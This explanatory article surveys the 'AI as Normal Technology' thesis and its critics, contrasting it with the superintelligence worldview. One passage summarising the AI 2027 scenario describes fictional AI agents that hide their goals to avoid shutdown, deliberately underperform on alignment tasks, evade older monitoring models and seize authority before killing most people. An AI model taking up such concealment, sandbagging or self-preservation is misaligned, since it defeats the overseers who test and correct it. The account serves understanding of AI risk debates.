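# AI as Normal Technology: The Thesis and Its Contrast with the Superintelligence Worldview

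## The essay and the view it opposes

AI as normal technology is the view that artificial intelligence is a familiar kind of technology that people can keep under control, however deeply it changes the economy. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out this view in the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, published it on 15 April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. Economists call these general-purpose technologies because most of the economy comes to use them and they prompt further inventions.

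The essay has four parts. In the first, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's large economic and social effects will take decades to arrive, because someone has to turn each new technique into a product and people then have to reorganise their work around it. The second part describes a world with AI far more advanced than that of 2025, in which a growing share of human work consists of specifying and supervising what AI systems do. The third covers risks: accidents, arms races, deliberate misuse, slower social harms, and misalignment, which is when an AI system fails to act as its developer or user intends. In the last part, on policy, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI and make society resilient to shocks. They warn that drastic measures against a hypothetical superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They presented the essay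 as a statement of their worldview and put off a point-by-point reply to the other side, which would have made the text several times longer.

The response to the essay surprised Narayanan and Kapoor. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025 to address common misreadings, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) called the essay the most influential thing either of them had done. They also renamed their newsletter after it and shifted the newsletter's focus from AI's present effects to the medium term. The newsletter had been called *AI Snake Oil* and had more than 60,000 readers by their count. The guide also announced a book, which they planned to finish in late 2026 and publish in 2027. As of December 2026, the book has not been published.

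In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor also name the view they oppose, a "superintelligence worldview" that they think dominates discussion of AI. People who hold it think that AI will probably become far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work, and that this is the main thing to prepare for. Their argument is sixty years old, and much of the essay makes sense only as an answer to it.

### The intelligence explosion

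The superintelligence view goes back to a 1965 article by the British statistician I. J. Good. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better machine than people can, its successor could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. People now call this loop recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI improves the methods for building AI, so each generation speeds up the next.

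Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote him often leave out that condition. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge thought that Good had not addressed the disturbing part. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge wrote that such a machine would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

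Good's paragraph is brisk. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, slowed it down into premises that an opponent can attack one at a time:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. Soon after that there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

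Each premise assumes that no disaster, loss of interest or deliberate ban gets in the way. Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. For the first premise, he argues that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely. For the rest, he relies on Good's argument. A machine more intelligent than any human is better than any human at designing machines, so it can design something more intelligent than the best machine humans can design. Since humans designed this machine, it can design something more intelligent than itself, and its successor can do the same.

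This argument implies a sequence of increasingly intelligent machines, but it does not establish how much each one improves on the last. The gains could keep shrinking, so that intelligence rises forever without passing some limit. The argument also assumes that intelligence can be measured and compared across very different minds. Chalmers flags this assumption, and Narayanan and Kapoor reject it.

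The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff raised the separate matter of speed in 1985. Suppose that computers double in speed with every two years of design work, and that the designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The second takes one year because the designers now work twice as fast, the third takes six months, and the infinite series adds up to four years. Chalmers grants that physics would stop the process well short of infinity, but he sees little reason to think that human brains are anywhere near the physical limit.

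People who accept the argument have a poor record of predicting dates. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century. In 1996 the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky expected the intelligence explosion by 2021, an estimate he later dropped. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. These errors make the forecasters' timing less credible but do not affect the argument's premises.

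The standard definition of superintelligence comes from Nick Bostrom, long a philosopher at Oxford. Wikipedia quotes him defining it as any intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it excels in only one domain.

Bostrom's worry about superintelligence starts from the idea that humans owe their dominant position to their brains. In *Superintelligence* (2009), a reply to a question from the website Edge, he writes that brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops, and that machines could lift it. An artificial neuron can work a million times faster than a biological one, he points out, and each new copy of a machine mind can start with everything its predecessors had learned. The abstract of his 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*,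 compares humans with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas. Humanity's fate would depend on the machine in the same way, though humans have one advantage, which is that they make the first move.

### From automated research to loss of control

Good, Chalmers and Bostrom all made their case before today's AI systems existed. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) retold it with those systems, in a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival some months behind it. It came out on 3 April 2025, twelve days before the essay. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with the blogger Scott Alexander, the accomplished forecaster Eli Lifland and two others. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. They wanted a forecast concrete enough for people to check years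 later.

OpenBrain builds AI models. A model is a very large artificial neural network whose numerical weights a computer adjusts over a huge number of examples until the network does well at its training task. A language model is first trained to predict text, using roughly as much text as the internet contains. The developer then trains it to follow instructions. An agent is a model with tools and memory, so it can pursue a goal over many steps, for instance by writing a program, running it and fixing what fails.

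For 2025 and 2026, the forecast mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. An especially important trend is the length of coding tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. METR, a group that tests AI systems, tracks this length, which doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated that if the trend kept accelerating, by March 2027 AI could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person years.

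In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses its agents to do AI research. The table lists the stages and their dates in the scenario. The last column shows how many times faster the company makes progress on algorithms than its staff would without AI. At 1.5, a week of work brings as much progress as a week and a half without AI.

| Date in the story | System | Ability | Research speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Codes well on clear instructions, poor at long tasks | 1.5 |
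| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Nearly as good as the top human research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Codes better than any human, faster and more cheaply | 4, rising to 10 by June |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Each copy does AI research better than any human | 50 |
| November 2027 | Agent-5 | Far beyond the best human researchers | no figure |

These numbers already account for bottlenecks. In the model, better algorithms supply only about half of AI progress, and computing power, which keeps growing at its usual pace, supplies the rest. A tenfold speed-up in algorithms therefore speeds up overall progress about fivefold (half of 10 plus half of 1 is 5.5). By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are thinking about 50 times faster than people, but research runs only 50 times faster because experiments use up scarce computing power. The acceleration is also temporary, because faster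 research reaches diminishing returns sooner. At a hundredfold speed-up, research that would have reached them after five to ten years does so after 18 to 37 days.

In the story, the risk of losing control comes from problems with alignment, the work of making an AI system act as its developer or user intends, and not from fast research alone. OpenBrain writes down goals and rules and trains its models to follow them, but nobody can look inside the network and confirm that the training worked. The training mostly rewards success at hard tasks. It rewards honesty only where a grader can verify it, and elsewhere a claim that only looks honest scores just as well. By spring 2027, people need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one, so the company uses older models to monitor the newer ones. Agent-4 develops its own aims, chiefly to keep doing research and gaining influence without being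 shut down, and conceals them.

The safety team finds some evidence against Agent-4. It gets better at some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to its network, as though it had been putting effort into doing them badly. Probes of its internals also detect a suspicious amount of activity related to deception. But the evidence is circumstantial and the Chinese company is two months behind, so a joint committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the system.

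In the "race" ending of AI 2027, Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4. Agent-5 wins authority by advising officials better than any human could and by lobbying well. Kokotajlo and colleagues deliberately give it no magical power to persuade anyone of anything. December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could have kept control. During 2028 the American and Chinese governments, each afraid of the other, put their AIs in charge of weapons programmes and of special zones full of robot factories. The following year the AIs make their own deal under cover of a peace agreement, and in mid-2030 the resulting system kills almost everyone with biological weapons. An alternative "slowdown" ending branches off at the committee's vote and leaves humans in control.

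Much of this chain consists of human decisions. The committee could have voted the other way, and the generals could have kept control of the weapons. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute these choices to the race with China and the system's apparently good record, an explanation that is as much about institutions as about machines. Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic about such decisions. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but argue that people can still prevent capable systems from acquiring that much power.

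The year in the title of *AI 2027* was the team's single most likely year, not a firm prediction, and they thought the key period of progress could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower. Their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were later. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028 by publication, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and Lifland's for a superhuman coder was 2030. A revision in July 2025 pushed the model's median back by another year and a half. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, their reply to the essay, the team expected the self-improvement loop to begin within two to ten years. They also denied that the loop requires a sudden jump, arguing that continuous progress can still be dangerously steep. The group has since released another project, *AI 2040*, according to the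 introduction to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). If 2027 passes quietly, that would be evidence against the scenario but would not refute the wider view.

The essay and the scenario both date from April 2025, and the AI of December 2026 is much more capable than anything their authors had seen by then. Agents can now often complete, unaided, programming jobs that would take an expert a day or more. AI writes most new code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI is becoming more capable but criticize how companies publicize its achievements. In May 2026, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, they and three colleagues examined Google's announcement that a few dozen agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. The prompt was many thousands of lines long, and Google had released neither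 the prompt nor the code. The five still counted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work on some kinds of task for very long periods without getting stuck.

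## What "normal" means

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor use the phrase "normal technology" to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and prescribe how to treat it. They describe AI as a tool under human control. They predict that it will stay one and that its effects will spread gradually, as those of earlier technologies did. They recommend that people keep control of it by familiar means, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

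Narayanan and Kapoor limit their prediction in two ways. They describe what they take to be the median outcome, without attaching probabilities to it. They also stop at the world of advanced AI described in the essay's second part, and say they do not know what comes after it. They point out that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about what an industrial world would look like, but could not have predicted electricity or computers.

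A reader can accept any one of the three claims without the other two. *AI 2027* could accept that the AI of 2025 was a tool, since its story starts with such systems, and still predict that people will lose control of later ones. Someone who gives catastrophe a one-in-ten chance could agree that the median outcome is ordinary but reject the prescription, because strict controls may be worth having as insurance. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody has good grounds for that estimate. Car insurers can count past accidents and poker players can calculate odds from the rules, but forecasters of AI catastrophe can do neither, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

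A reader can also accept the prescription without the prediction. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call the thesis "as much a prescription as a prediction", because they believe human choices could lead to radically different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*. Someone who fears that future could therefore support much of what they recommend. They expect early warning systems, whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government to help however AI develops. Some of their other recommendations depend on the prediction. For example, open release of powerful models stops a few companies from dominating the market, but Narayanan and Kapoor concede that it might make a superintelligence harder to control.

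### What the word denies and what it allows

Calling AI "normal" is above all a rejection of technological determinism, the idea that a technology determines its own effects on society. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecast 2026 five years in advance, long before *AI 2027*. They found his predictions about the technology eerily accurate, but he was mostly wrong about the direction of its social effects, as he later conceded. AI companions surprised most observers, while the widely expected use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised by September 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that such effects depend on how people and the technology interact, so nobody can predict them from the technology alone.

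"AI as Normal Technology" also rejects the idea that AI decides its own future, and it objects to treating AI as something like a separate species. Finally, it denies that keeping control of AI requires drastic intervention. This last claim needs a separate argument, because people may have a choice about how a technology affects them and still need drastic measures to exercise it, as governments decided in the case of nuclear weapons.

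Narayanan and Kapoor do not use "normal" to mean that AI is mundane. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) said that AI is not like a hammer or a toothbrush and put it on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The technology historian Lee Vinsel (2026) does use the word in its everyday sense. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, he finds people's adoption of generative AI so ordinary that it is boring. Narayanan and Kapoor could agree with him about the present, but they expect the eventual changes to working life to be radical.

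Calling AI normal does not mean it is harmless. The Industrial Revolution brought exploitation and harsh working conditions, and "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicts that AI will bring similar trouble, such as inequality, mass surveillance and heavy job losses in particular occupations. The essay argues that if AI is normal, these harms deserve far more attention than the catastrophic ones, because they come from people and organisations using AI to advance their own interests.

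Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so "normal" does not mean that progress will stall. Neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough is therefore evidence for or against the thesis. Interest in the essay rose after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, and Narayanan and Kapoor thought these new sympathisers might have misunderstood it.

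Narayanan and Kapoor admit that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They kept "normal" to tell readers that they were offering an alternative to the idea of AI as an exception. They deliberately didn't write "AI as *a* normal technology" because they mean the whole range of techniques called AI, not just large language models or any other single kind. They don't claim to have sorted technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They only want people to treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies.

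### Hard cases

Electricity is an easy example of a "normal" technology because it changed nearly everything over decades and people never lost control of it. Other technologies show how broad the term has to be.

Social media is a case that went badly. The algorithms that choose what appears in a feed are a form of AI, and competition from TikTok pushed rival companies to rely on them more. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that market forces arguably failed to align the companies' revenues with the public good and that regulators were slow to act. They contrast this with self-driving cars, where Waymo, the company with the strongest reputation for safety, also did best commercially, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence. A crash is easy to trace to a faulty product and damages the company at once, whereas researchers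 still disagree about which social ills come from social media. Transport has also had more than a century to develop safety standards, and in the early decades of the car few people thought safety was the manufacturer's job.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Calling AI normal therefore means only that its problems will be of a familiar type. A normal technology can still do widespread damage for years before institutions respond, if they ever do.

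Nuclear technology is a harder case, because the same physics produced both a power source and a weapon. Countries raced to build bombs, but there was no comparable race to build unsafe power stations. Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation is that a country that runs its reactors carelessly mostly hurts itself. Fallout from Chernobyl reached much of Europe, but the Soviet Union still had good reason to regret the accident. Fear of accidents also caused a backlash that held the industry back in many places. Narayanan and Kapoor think accidents with civilian AI will follow the pattern of nuclear power, so they see no straightforward reason for countries to compete by lowering their safety standards.

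*AI as Normal Technology* accepts that the comparison with weapons may be apt for military AI, but it leaves military AI out because that involves classified capabilities and dynamics of its own. This is a large omission, because in the "race" ending of *AI 2027* governments hand their weapons programmes to AI. An argument that excludes military AI cannot rule out that step, even if it holds for hospitals and banks.

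### Is it the wrong word?

A common complaint is that the name misleads people about what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. They foresee AI that can do much of today's office work, while people specify the work and check it. Earlier machines mostly took over physical and repetitive labour, and people moved into jobs that required more thought. If machines take over the thinking too, workers would have no obvious jobs to move into, and a reader might reasonably object to calling that future normal. Narayanan accepts that people assume they know what the word means and so misunderstand the argument. He replies that the phrase is the name of a 15,000-word framework, not a slogan.

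In a review for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Paul Ohm praises the phrase "normal technology" because people will misinterpret it constructively. He calls it a "rhetorical shrink ray" that cuts grand claims about AI down to size and helps lawmakers see that they can use their ordinary procedures. Above all, he likes that it puts the burden of proof on those who say the coming decades will be unlike anything in human history. That is a fair default for a claim about history, but it doesn't settle how much evidence a government should demand before it guards against an unprecedented danger.

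The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman objects for a different reason in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025). He accepts the economic argument but thinks "normal" also implies that AI behaves in ways people can understand. His example for the economic argument is the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group that uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology. It employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists.

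Zuckerman's counterexample is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. For about 24 hours in May 2025, it answered most questions, even ones about the weather, with debunked claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. When the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci asked why, Grok attributed the answers to its system prompt, the hidden instructions that the company sends with every question. An engineer may have written a bad instruction, or Grok's explanation may have been plausible but made up. Zuckerman finds either possibility strange. In his forty years of programming, the uncertainty had always come from his own mistakes, while the computer remained strictly logical. Now companies write hundreds of rules to restrain systems whose behaviour they cannot fully predict.

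Narayanan and Kapoor can accept most of this. Their claim is about how a technology and a society affect each other, and they treat unpredictable behaviour as one reason people adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. Zuckerman's point is a stronger objection to their confidence that people can control AI. If AI systems fail in ways nobody thought to test for, passing the tests is weaker evidence of safety than it is for a bridge or a conventional program.

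### Normal economics and abnormal dangers

The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepts half of the thesis. He calls the essay one of the best things he has read about AI and says that financial bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs, and a dangerous early period before regulation catches up look alarming but are normal for a new technology. The economic evidence fits this view, since three and a half years after ChatGPT came out, American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and radiologists' employment and wages were still rising.

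Thompson's doubts are about AI's dangers. Cars changed the world, he writes, but they did not turn themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's May 2026 reply, he thinks AI is abnormal because it can gain dangerous new abilities that even its developers did not expect. He concludes that this justifies "extraordinary" regulation, including bans on releasing products that are too dangerous.

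His split is legitimate. Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that their economic and safety arguments overlap little and a reader can accept one without the other. In the reply, they explain why this holds for misuse. Companies adopt AI slowly because they have to reorganise their work around it, but a criminal with a new hacking tool does not. The risk of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the technology.

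Since Thompson had not defined "extraordinary", Kapoor and Narayanan did. They describe a scale, on which an intervention ranks higher the more of these features it has:

1. It restricts an activity because of harms that people anticipate, without evidence that they have occurred. It ranks higher still if less restrictive alternatives exist.
2. It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse.
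3. It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

The higher an intervention ranks, the stronger its justification has to be. Kapoor and Narayanan rank voluntary safety tests before a model's release low on the scale and consider American export controls on chips modest. They mainly criticize nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI. Nuclear nonproliferation has taken a treaty, international inspections, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It has worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no such bottleneck, because the main techniques are public and openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities scarce would therefore have to keep adding stricter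 controls. It might start by licensing models and end up restricting the movement of researchers.

Kapoor and Narayanan also cite precedents. In the 1990s, the American government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. But they acknowledge that after the invention of dynamite led to a wave of terrorism, Americans accepted a lasting expansion of government surveillance.

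Their alternative is resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. When worms began to spread across the internet, companies paid people to report security flaws, improved their browsers and fixed bugs faster. Nobody restricted access to computers. Free tools have for years found such flaws at a scale no human can match, and defenders have benefited most because they know their own systems better than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend defending against biological weapons with better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials. These measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

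The reply is more convincing about the drawbacks of extraordinary measures than about whether AI's dangers are normal. Its definition also makes some everyday regulation partly extraordinary. Governments routinely keep a medicine off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe, which is a restriction based on anticipated harm. A law that required similar proof for the most capable AI models would have at most the first two features on the list, and legislators could pass it in the usual way. Resilience also requires a government to fund programmes and coordinate many agencies, which Kapoor and Narayanan admit the United States does badly. They do not expect the transition to be smooth by default, and they say schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. They and Thompson largely agree that governments that fail to prepare may be forced into the extraordinary measures anyway.

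### Does "normal" invite acceptance?

Audrey Watters, a critic of educational technology, objects to the word "normal" because of its effect on readers. Narayanan and Kapoor's previous book was *AI Snake Oil*, and in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Watters (2026) asks what changed between "snake oil" and "normal". She doubts that AI now works as advertised and suggests that people have simply become used to the deception. She grants that Narayanan and Kapoor wanted to counter exaggerated stories of doom in which only technology has agency. But she argues that placing AI in a long line of ordinary technologies tells another story of inevitability, in which science always moves towards progress. She draws on the historian David Noble, who studied factory automation in post-war America and concluded that engineers worked on what owners and government agencies wanted and were never neutral servants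 of progress.

This account of the thesis is partly wrong. Watters takes "normal" to mean mundane, and she attributes a belief in inevitable progress to Narayanan and Kapoor, who say that progress is not automatic. Her suspicion about acceptance is better founded. Two weeks before her talk, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation and set out its position between two errors: believing that superintelligence will remove every obstacle to change, and treating existing professions and institutions as fixed and demanding that technology fit around them. They cite opposition to self-driving cars and bans on legal advice from AI as examples of resistance that holds up progress. They want institutions to change so that society gets the benefits of AI, and they value slowing down mainly as a way to gain time, whereas Watters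 wants people to be able to refuse.

Ohm, who likes the label, shares some of her worry. In Jotwell he writes that Narayanan and Kapoor rely too much on resilience and give too little attention to how AI strengthens those who are already powerful. He thinks *AI Snake Oil* was more combative than the mild proposals of the later essays.

### What the thesis excludes

Narayanan and Kapoor reduce the thesis to a causal claim that there is a long chain of steps between increases in AI's capabilities and their effects on society, and that people can intervene at many of those steps. They call this a very weak claim and say that many readers find it almost tautological. They state it anyway because people who expect superintelligence find the opposite view just as obvious. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) describes the disagreement in similar terms in *AI is not a normal technology*. If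 AI can come to do everything a human can do, only better, then almost by definition no jobs will be left; otherwise, some will.

In its weakest form, the thesis is compatible with *AI 2027*, because people in that story could have intervened at many points, such as the committee's vote on Agent-4. The disagreement begins with Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger claim that AI cannot remove the outside limits on its power by improving its own design. In *AI 2027*, AI removes those limits by giving officials such good advice that they hand over authority.

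If the stronger claim is true, no advance inside a laboratory will by itself automate a large part of the economy within a year or two; people will not rush to hand high-stakes decisions to AI, even where no law stops them; and developers will not need to solve alignment before society can keep advanced AI under control. Observers could see any of these predictions fail. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor name the speed of adoption as a key thing to watch.

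The scope of the thesis has narrowed, however. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor said it would hold even if AI began to improve its own capabilities, though they added in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. By July 2026, Narayanan was defending the framework as correct "unless and until" a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement arrives. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. But recursive self-improvement is the main event that proponents of the superintelligence worldview predict. If the framework applies only until then, it cannot show that the event would be harmless.

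## Invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the chain between AI's capabilities and its effects on society into four stages. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they define the stages as follows:

- Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, that make AI better at carrying out tasks.
- Innovation is the development of products and applications that consumers and businesses can use.
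- Adoption is the decision by a person, a team or a firm to use a technology.
- Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises. If a technology is disruptive enough, firms may have to reorganise, and norms and laws may have to change.

In these terms, the language model behind ChatGPT was an invention and ChatGPT itself was an innovation. Scholars of technology distinguished such stages long before AI. Narayanan and Kapoor use them to argue that each stage has its own limits on speed, so faster progress in AI methods does not bring equally fast economic change. The measures in the table below and most of the limits come from slides for a World Bank talk in which Narayanan summarised the essay. An uplift study compares how well professionals work with and without an AI product.

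| Stage | Inputs | Output | Speed limits | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Research ideas, data, computing power | Methods with new capabilities | Herding around popular ideas, hardware, cost | Benchmarks |
| Innovation | Methods, knowledge of a field, trials in real conditions | Products | Unreliability, the last stretch from demonstration to product | Uplift studies |
| Adoption | Products, users' time | New individual habits | Learning curves, worries about safety | Surveys |
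| Diffusion | Widespread use, new ways of organising work | Economic and social change | Reorganisation, laws, norms | Economic indicators |

The argument depends least on the limits to invention. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their case would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. One limit is that researchers herd around popular ideas. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades because other ideas were more popular, and Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed more than a billion citations, found that new ideas struggle most in fields that publish the most papers. AI's progress since 2025 suggests that herding does little to slow invention, but it doesn't affect the limits in the other three rows of the table.

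The line between adoption and diffusion is less obvious. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor use "adoption" for what people can do alone, such as learning to use a tool, and "diffusion" for changes to organisations and laws that many people have to agree on. Agreement can take decades. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the enormous downsides of not modernising it have become clear.

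### From a language model to a reorganised team

AI has gone furthest through the four stages in software development. A language model can write code in a chat window, but the programmer has to copy the code into the project and explain how the rest of the project works. An AI code editor such as Cursor puts the model inside the program where programmers write code and gives it access to their files. For the model to work as an agent, engineers also have to build a scaffold, the layer of code, prompts and tools that lets it act by itself. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues noted that the scaffold in Google's operating-system experiment of May 2026 had specialised roles, including an agent that checked for cheating by other agents.

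Programmers adopted these products quickly. Coding agents often leave traces in a project's records, for example by listing themselves as co-authors of a change. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes and Matricon (2026) searched for such traces in 128,018 projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They estimated that between 22% and 29% of the projects had adopted agents, only months after the tools became common in the first half of 2025. The estimate doesn't measure how much of the work the agents did.

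Reorganising the work has taken longer. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, describe software development as a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to build, designing and writing the program, and delivering a tested product for which the team is accountable. AI mainly speeds up the middle layer, which is only part of the job. Studies from before coding agents found that developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time writing code.

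Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence for the sandwich is a study of 100,000 GitHub developers. Agents increased the amount of code they wrote eightfold but the number of releases by only 30%, though that would be a large gain in most industries. In September 2026, Narayanan wrote that AI was writing nearly all the code at many companies and teams, but that they were shipping software only moderately faster. He thought it was still unclear whether the software's users were better off.

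In a reorganised team, engineers spend most of their effort specifying the work and supervising agents, a job Narayanan and Kapoor compare to operating a crane. The developer Simon Willison has said that supervising agents leaves him mentally exhausted by 11 a.m. In one collection of sessions from volunteers, only 44% of the agents' code survived into the developers' saved changes. Managers can also require people to use AI without getting the benefits. A data scientist at Block said the payments company had forced AI on everyone, yet she saw "very limited gains in productivity".

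The software evidence shows that the stages can move at very different speeds. It doesn't establish that people will keep handling the outer layers of the sandwich, working out what users want and testing the software, because future agents might do both. Narayanan and Kapoor give two further arguments that people will. The first is that companies will still want a person to answer for what they ship. The second is that once AI can make a certain kind of decision, every competitor can use it, so human judgement moves to harder decisions. Both arguments are plausible, but they are predictions about how companies will behave.

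The last stage could also look quite different. Narayanan's World Bank slides start with language models and AI code editors too, but continue with individuals making simple apps for themselves and end with "extreme personalization". The same invention could therefore lead to reorganised software companies, people making their own software, or both.

### Why better methods do not become products by themselves

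In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe progress in AI methods as a ladder of generality. Each rung builds on the ones below it, reduces the effort a programmer needs to get a computer to do a new task, and increases the number of tasks that a given amount of effort can cover. Programmable computers removed the need to build a new machine for every task. Machine learning let programmers collect examples instead of working out the logic of each task. Large language models can often do a new task when given only an instruction.

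Climbing the ladder has nearly eliminated product development for some products. Language models made a translation app almost trivial to build, and AlphaZero, a game-playing system from Google's DeepMind, needed little more than the rules of chess and enough computing power to become better than any human. But reaching a rung that does the same for every product may take more steps than it appears to. Researchers often say that AI needs to learn from fewer examples, for instance, yet language models already do this for a limited set of tasks when the examples are in the prompt. There may be no single breakthrough that extends the ability to all other tasks.

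AI researchers call the pattern behind the ladder the "bitter lesson". General methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human expertise, usually by a wide margin. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this holds for methods but say it has never been close to true of products. Social media companies' recommendation systems run on increasingly general machine-learning models, but programmers still had to write the business rules, the interface and the other parts by hand, which together can amount to around a million lines of code.

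That example is dated, since agents can now write much of such code. But someone still has to choose the business rules, and discovering that they are wrong has not become easier in the same way. The bitter lesson may therefore apply to building software before it applies to deciding what the software should do.

Reliability is a bigger obstacle where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor call the difference between what a system can do and what it does dependably the capability–reliability gap. AlphaZero learned by playing itself for a few hours, and losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data for the next version. That took more than two decades, because developers could not safely have the cars drive vastly more in each round. Mistakes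 in booking travel or answering customers' complaints are less dangerous than mistakes in driving, but they are still serious enough that companies cannot simply let an agent learn by making them.

In the AI Futures Project reply, Scott Alexander objects that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. He argues that if AI needs decades, it is because it learns too little from each example, which researchers can improve. He is right that learning to drive requires no fixed minimum number of miles. But a company that wants to put thousands of driverless cars on the road must also test how they fail in rare situations, however quickly they learn. The objection is therefore stronger against the claim that AI will always learn slowly than against the claim that people will be slow to trust it.

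Developers also need tacit knowledge, which makes up much of what an organisation knows, such as which rules its staff quietly ignore or which customer needs a phone call before an invoice. They cannot get this from the internet. They have to put a product into use, see what goes wrong and revise it repeatedly, so innovation and adoption depend on each other. For complex work, developers may have to repeat this process in each organisation, especially where privacy rules or commercial secrecy prevent data sharing. Some knowledge also requires experiments on people, as in drug trials and economic policy, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that societies will or should let AI developers scale those up rapidly.

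Alexander again points to the available data. ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and an AI that learned efficiently might learn a great deal from them. This reply is reasonable where users describe their work in detail. It is much weaker for things they never think to mention, or for finding out whether a new drug is safe.

### The bar exam and construct validity

If methods and products are different, people need different ways of measuring them. A test has construct validity if it measures what its designers mean it to measure. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise. The exam emphasises knowledge of the law over the practical skills that are hard to test in a standard format, and language models are good at recalling and applying memorised material.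 A high score is good evidence that a person will make a competent lawyer, because people who know the law that well usually have other abilities too. It is therefore much weaker evidence that a language model can do a lawyer's work.

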